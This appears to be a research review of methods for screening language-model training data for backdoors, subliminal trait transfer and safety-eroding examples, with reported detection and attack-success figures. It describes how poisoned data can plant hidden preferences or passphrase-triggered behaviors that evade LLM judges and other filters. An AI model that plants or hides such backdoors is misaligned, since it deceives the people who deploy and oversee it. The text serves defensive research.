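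Small models are useful for screening only if they learn the same backdoor as larger ones. In the gibberish experiments, they learned it from the same 250 documents. With the command backdoor, CT would examine the model before the clean training. At that point, the 0.6B model produced the command in at least one of 32 responses for 8.0% of prompts, the 1.7B model for 2.9% and the 4B model for 30.2%, with large differences between runs. After the clean training, the 0.6B agent produced the command in 0.7% of single responses and the 4B agent in half of them. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining the backdoor through later training. If so, a small model may learn the poison well enough for screening but forget it sooner.

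### Traits that no single example shows

The attacks described so far leave something in each poison sample, even if it is only a wrong label or a slight distortion. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. In the experiment, as summarized in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything but numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining lists names cats as its favorite animal more often than before.

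Such a list contains only digits, so a reader who inspects it finds nothing to object to. The trait seems to pass to the student through a small share of tokens, where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Hiding those tokens from the student during training largely stops the effect, but finding them requires other teachers for comparison.

The original effect is fragile and nearly vanished when Cloud and colleagues trained one company's model on numbers from another's. Nief and colleagues found that in the openly available models they tested, the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small add-on to the model's weights. An add-on of moderate size worked best, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The conversation also had to open with the same standing instruction as in training. One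 student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that instruction and in 13% without it, against 9% before fine-tuning. Because pretraining changes all the weights, a subliminal attack on it looks unlikely, though fine-tuning data remains exposed. *Beyond Owls*, an October 2026 paper, reports that subliminal learning can also transfer backdoors.

Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tried to find the responsible examples without reading them. They used the model's gradients to estimate how much each list of numbers pushes the student toward the animal in question. Ranking whole lists by this estimate worked well for one model's preference for dogs, but for another model it hardly worked for any animal except dogs. Scores for single tokens were more reliable. Weckbecker and colleagues think the signal is in a few tokens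 scattered over many lists, so averaging over a list weakens it. Using their method also requires knowing which trait to look for, and a screener usually doesn't.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) described a sturdier version. The researchers instructed a teacher model to favor a target, such as the United Kingdom, while briefly answering 52,000 everyday prompts. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or that a language-model judge flagged as favoring it. The remaining answers included "A software intermediary" in response to a question about what an API is. Student models from several families trained on the remaining answers still came to favor the target, and a variant tied the preference to a secret passphrase.

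None of the 11 defenses applied to the data consistently stopped the attack. One gave the judge a full description of the attack and its target, and another had a different model rewrite every answer. Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and SPECTRE also failed when run on numerical summaries of the texts. The test put these detectors at a disadvantage because they look for a poisoned minority, and by default every example in these datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for comparison. CT has the same limitation. The success of this attack, unlike that of the gibberish backdoor, depended more on the share of poisoned samples than on their number. Someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset could therefore use it, but an outsider who can add only a few pages to the web hardly could.

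Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on labeled samples to tell clean answers from those written for each of four targets. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five groups, so a single answer carries very little evidence of which group it belongs to.

A made-up case shows why that defeats a filter that judges examples one at a time. Suppose a phrase occurs in 50% of clean answers and 51% of poisoned ones. Anyone guessing which group a single answer came from will be wrong at least 49.5% of the time. But across 52,000 poisoned answers, the phrase appears in about 520 more of them than expected, which is 4.6 standard deviations and far too many to be chance. A student model can pick up the difference because it learns from all the answers together. A screener with a clean dataset for comparison could detect it too, but still wouldn't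 know which answers to delete.

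## Ways to screen language model training data for hidden behaviors

The screening method that takes the least compute is to inspect the words in the training text without training a model on them. Other methods examine how a model's activations or parameters respond to each example, and a few change the training itself, as confusion training does.

### Filters that only read the text

A perplexity filter looks for words that do not fit their surroundings. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens, it is

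exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

ONION, a filter from 2021, deletes each word of a sentence in turn and recomputes the sentence's perplexity. A meaningless trigger such as "cf" makes a sentence much harder to predict, so ONION removes any word whose deletion lowers the perplexity by more than a set threshold.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, tested ONION on four question-answering datasets. They poisoned 10% of the training samples so that a trigger made Llama-2-7B add a malicious link to its answer. Without a defense, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 50% and 99.5%. The table shows the ASR with ONION.

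| Trigger | WebQA | FreebaseQA | CoQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 5.9% | 91.1% | 96.4% | 92.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 1.1% | 91.4% | 96.8% | 83.3% |
| Words in two parts of the prompt | 1.5% | 17.6% | 93.0% | 53.0% |
| Text rewritten in the style of the Bible | 92.6% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |

A Bible-style rewrite contains no single word that stands out, and the words of an inserted sentence make each other predictable. The rare word should have been easier to catch, but ONION stopped it on only one dataset. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* that defenses built on small language models work poorly on long inputs. Input length probably doesn't fully explain the result, because FreebaseQA's questions come without a passage to read. ONION also deleted useful words, and on WebQA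 the share of exactly correct answers fell from about 40% to between 18% and 29%.

A language model acting as a judge evaluates what an example means, so it can flag a malicious link whatever the trigger looks like. It has little evidence to use when the whole example looks harmless. For instance, the Phantom Transfer attack evaded a judge that had a full description of the attack.

### Ordinary examples that weaken safety

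Training data can also have harmful effects that nobody planned. Models trained to refuse harmful requests often start to comply after fine-tuning on everyday instructions, and He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the examples responsible. The Princeton researchers used the gradient g(z), which lists how the loss on an example z changes with each parameter. One training step of size η on z lowers the loss on another example z′ by approximately

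η · ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩

The inner product ⟨ , ⟩ is large when the two gradients point the same way. If the gradient of a harmless list of tips resembles that of a harmful answer, training on the list makes the harmful answer more likely.

He and colleagues took ten harmful requests and averaged the gradients of harmful answers to them (g_harm) and of refusals (g_safe). They then gave each training example the score

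⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. The model then fully complied with 66.5% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave almost the same rate, 65.8%. Scoring examples by the similarity of their hidden states instead of their gradients worked slightly better on Alpaca (71%) but worse on Dolly, another instruction dataset (32%, compared with 53% for gradients).

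The gradient score did not work without the refusals. Without g_safe, the 100 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples did more damage (53% compliance) than the 100 highest-scoring ones (47%). With g_safe, the rate for the lowest-scoring examples fell to 4%. Many of the selected examples were lists or math problems, which contain nothing a content filter would flag.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain description of the trait and computes the vector as the difference between the model's average activations with and without the trait. To screen data, the user measures how far each example's activations differ along that direction from those for the model's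 own responses. A large difference suggests that training on the example would push the model toward the trait.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, apply the same kind of calculation to one trait, compliance with harmful requests. They start from 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The vector v is the average activation for the harmful answers minus the average for the refusals, at the layer where the two groups separate most clearly. A training example with answer y′ gets the score

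(h(y′) − h(y)) · v

where h is the average activation over an answer's tokens and y is the answer that the model itself would have given. Generating y for every example is slow, so DataShield uses the activation at the last token of the prompt instead of h(y).

To test whether the scores predict the effect of fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the 1,000 examples with the highest scores, and separately on the 1,000 with the lowest. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with Llama Guard, a model that judges whether text is unsafe. The table shows what share of the harmful requests in one benchmark the fine-tuned models answered.

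| Model and dataset | Random examples | DataShield, highest | DataShield, lowest | Llama Guard, highest | Llama Guard, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 36.8% | 63.8% | 1.5% | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 37.0% | 91.0% | 2.0% | 82.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 26.3% | 47.0% | 0.8% | 40.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 21.5% | 84.8% | 3.3% | 40.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 26.3% | 45.5% | 0% | 44.3% | 27.5% |
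| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 26.8% | 83.5% | 10.2% | 80.0% | 51.0% |

DataShield's scores predicted the direction of the change in all six cases. On Dolly, the examples that Llama Guard rated safest did more damage than random ones. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation above 0.9 between a dataset's average score and GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the dataset's answers were. That correlation is about answers already in the data, so the table is better evidence about the effects of training.

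Removing risky examples from a dataset only partly reversed the loss of safety from fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 answered 11% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 62% after fine-tuning on 10,000 Alpaca examples. When Zhang and colleagues first removed the highest-scoring fifth of the examples, the share fell to 33%. On Dolly, it fell from 81% to 47%. With the gradient score of He and colleagues, the share was 52% on Alpaca and 72% on Dolly. With SEAL, which trains an extra model to rank examples by their loss, it was 43% and 54%.

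Some figures for the rival methods look like copying errors. SEAL, for example, has identical results for its highest- and lowest-scoring examples in 16 of 18 tests. The evidence that DataShield outperforms these methods is therefore weaker than the evidence that its own scores have an effect. The tests also didn't include an attacker, and someone who knew the vector could try to write poison that barely shifts the activations in that direction.

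A different method with the same name, *DataShield* (2026), combines safe and unsafe directions from several models. It can also exclude only the risky part of an answer from training.

### Gradient scores for a million examples

Full gradients are too large to store for every example in a big dataset. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, developed SimpleLoRIF, which computes gradients only in the last four blocks of the network. It shrinks each layer's gradient to a 32-by-32 grid with fixed random matrices, then approximates the grid by the product of two lists of 32 numbers, u and v. The similarity between two examples is

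Σ over layers of (u · u′)(v · v′)

Eight H100 GPUs processed the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, an instruction dataset, in about an hour. At that speed, 260 million documents of similar length would take about 12 days.

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They collected such answers from two fine-tuned models and compared the gradients of these answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code samples. The AUROC was 60.4% for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff with an FPR of 1% would catch about 2.5% of the insecure samples for Qwen and 22% for Mistral. The test also used models that were already misaligned and answers already known to be harmful, so this setup suits an investigation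 after the fact better than a first screening.

They then removed the fifth of Tulu 3 that was most similar to 43,469 unsafe answers. They computed the gradients with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and trained larger models on the remaining data. The table shows how often GCG, a jailbreak that adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request, succeeded after training.

| Model | All data | Random fifth removed | Judge | He and colleagues | SimpleLoRIF |
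|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2, 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The judge, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, rated the safety of each example from 0 to 5. Removing the 20% of examples it rated least safe had little effect on the three smaller models. The abstract of *Follow the Gradient* reports a relative reduction of up to 22%, which equals 10.7 percentage points for Qwen. A high SimpleLoRIF score does not prove that an example is harmful, since the examples removed for high scores included a plain refusal of a criminal request.

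### Gradients that reveal a backdoor

The gradient scores described so far need examples of the unwanted behavior. GraCeFul and GradSentry, both from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, do without them.

GraCeFul, the method of Wu and colleagues, computes each sample's gradient in the network's last layer. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which separates coarse patterns from fine ones, and keeps the coarsest 1/64 of the result. It then compresses this to 32 numbers per sample, splits the dataset into two clusters, and discards the smaller one. Like Activation Clustering, it finds two groups whether or not the data is poisoned. On an unpoisoned version of WebQA, it discarded 48% of the samples.

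GradSentry avoids this by scoring each sample on its own. It computes the 16 largest singular values σ₁, …, σ₁₆ of part of the last layer's gradient, which measure the gradient's strength in 16 independent directions. With pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ, the score is

−(Σ pⱼ · log pⱼ) / log 16

GradSentry's score is 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a clean sample mostly reinforces a few directions the model already uses, whereas a poison sample must both preserve the normal task and teach the backdoor. GradSentry sets its cutoff at the low point between the two peaks in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if there are no clear peaks.

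GradSentry found all the poison in each of the 16 combinations of dataset and trigger on which ONION's results were uneven, and the ASR fell to zero. It also found all the poison at every poison rate from 1% to 90%. On three datasets, at least 95% of its flags were correct, but on WebQA only 54% to 58% were. It flagged 10.6% of the samples in unpoisoned WebQA. At that FPR and a poison rate of 1%, only about one flag in 12 would be correct.

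All of these attacks add the same link to the answer, so the results don't show whether GradSentry would detect a backdoor whose harmful output varies from sample to sample.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about GradSentry and dilutes the poison by adding ordinary sentences to each poisoned prompt and putting the first 50% or 70% of the genuine answer before the link. GradSentry still found all the poisoned samples in all four datasets. But in Wu and colleagues' tests, the standard attacks already put the link after the complete answer. If the standard attacks in *GradSentry* do the same, the diluted samples contained less of the genuine answer than the undiluted ones. A stronger attacker would search for poisoned text with a low GradSentry score, but Zhao and colleagues leave that test to future work.

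### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the loss on a test example t would change if training gave an example z slightly more weight:

−g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It adjusts for how strongly the training data as a whole constrains each direction in parameter space, which a plain inner product of gradients does not account for.

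*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies this to models that summarize text, where the poison might pair a positive document with a negative summary. The defender fine-tunes a model on the suspect data in the ordinary way, ranks the samples by the size of their influence, and passes the top 20% to a filter that checks their meaning. Influence only narrows the search, since at a poison rate of 1%, at least 95% of the samples in that top 20% would be clean.

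Results for harmful text in general are less encouraging. In one experiment, *IF-GUIDE* (2025) retrained a 160-million-parameter model after removing up to 10% of the training data, chosen by its influence on toxic text. This reduced the model's toxicity by at most 10%.

### Honeypots that absorb the backdoor

Honeypot modules are the closest relative of CT for text, because they deliberately train part of a network to learn the backdoor. Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, observed that the early layers of a pretrained language model contain enough information to recognize a trigger but too little to judge, for instance, whether a movie review is positive. Their defense uses this difference while fine-tuning a classifier:

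1. Attach a small classifier, the honeypot, to the first layer and train it on the suspect data for one epoch.
2. Train the main network as well. For each sample, compute W, the honeypot's loss on that sample divided by the main network's recent average loss.
3. Leave samples with W below 0.1 out of the main network's training.
4. Throw the honeypot away after training.

The honeypot uses the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the sample's label and q is 0.5. Compared with the ordinary loss, this multiplies each sample's gradient by p^q, which gives relatively more weight to samples whose labels the honeypot already predicts well, and in the first layer those are mostly poison samples.

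The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on SST-2, a set of movie reviews, when 5% of the training data is poisoned. Moderate fitting limits the network's capacity and training so that it learns the task but not the backdoor.

| Defense | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Bible style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ONION | 21.9% | 91.4% | 98.5% | 100% |
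| STRIP | 98.2% | 100% | 75.9% | 62.3% |
| Moderate fitting | 16.4% | 52.2% | 60.5% | 59.1% |
| Honeypot | 6.6% | 7.7% | 20.9% | 22.9% |

The honeypot lowered average accuracy from 94.4% to 93.1%, but its performance depends on its settings. Setting the cutoff for W to 0.05 raised the ASR for the rare word to 35%, and setting it to 0.8 lowered accuracy to 67%. Attaching the honeypot to the fourth layer or later also weakened the defense.

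Tang and colleagues tested three ways to make poison harder for the honeypot to learn: fewer poison samples, cover samples, and partial triggers during training. Adap-Blend is based on the last two. The attack success rate stayed below 25% even when the attacker combined all three, compared with 91% without the defense. A more direct test would use a trigger that depends on a text's meaning, because the early layers barely represent meaning.

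Later researchers have extended the idea to other language models. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a Russian news report, describes a method that adds several specialized blocks to a model and steers the backdoor into one of them during training. The developer then disables that block by setting one control parameter to zero. The tests covered four model families and three kinds of attack, and in most of them the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%.

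*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another deliberate use of a backdoor. The defender plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger to displace the unknown one, then makes the model unlearn the planted one. In 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning removed almost all of the rest. Like the honeypot, this method produces a repaired model, not a list of poison samples.

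### What carries over from confusion training

CT combines trusted reference data, a throwaway model and altered training. The table shows what each method uses of these.

| Method | Reference data | Extra model or module | Altered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | None | Existing language model, to measure perplexity | No |
| Language-model judge | None | Existing language model, to rate examples | No |
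| He and colleagues | Harmful requests with harmful answers and refusals | None | No |
| DataShield (compliance vector) | Harmful requests with harmful answers and refusals | None | No |
| SEAL | Safe examples | Throwaway ranking model | Yes, for the ranking model |
| SimpleLoRIF | Unsafe answers | Small existing model, to compute gradients | No |
| GraCeFul and GradSentry | None | None | No |
| *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* | Test examples | Model fine-tuned on the suspect data | No |
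| Honeypot | None | Throwaway module | Yes |

Most of these methods differ from CT in their reference data. A screener who uses harmful answers as a reference has to know in advance which behavior to look for. With CT, the screener uses clean examples and can find a backdoor without knowing what it does.

A literature search found no attempt to run confusion training on a model that generates text. The question-answering datasets from *GradSentry* would suit a first test because their poisoned answers all end with the same link, which a model might still predict after confusion training had ruined its ordinary answers. But GradSentry already finds all the poison in those datasets, so to be useful, confusion training would have to work on attacks whose harmful output varies.
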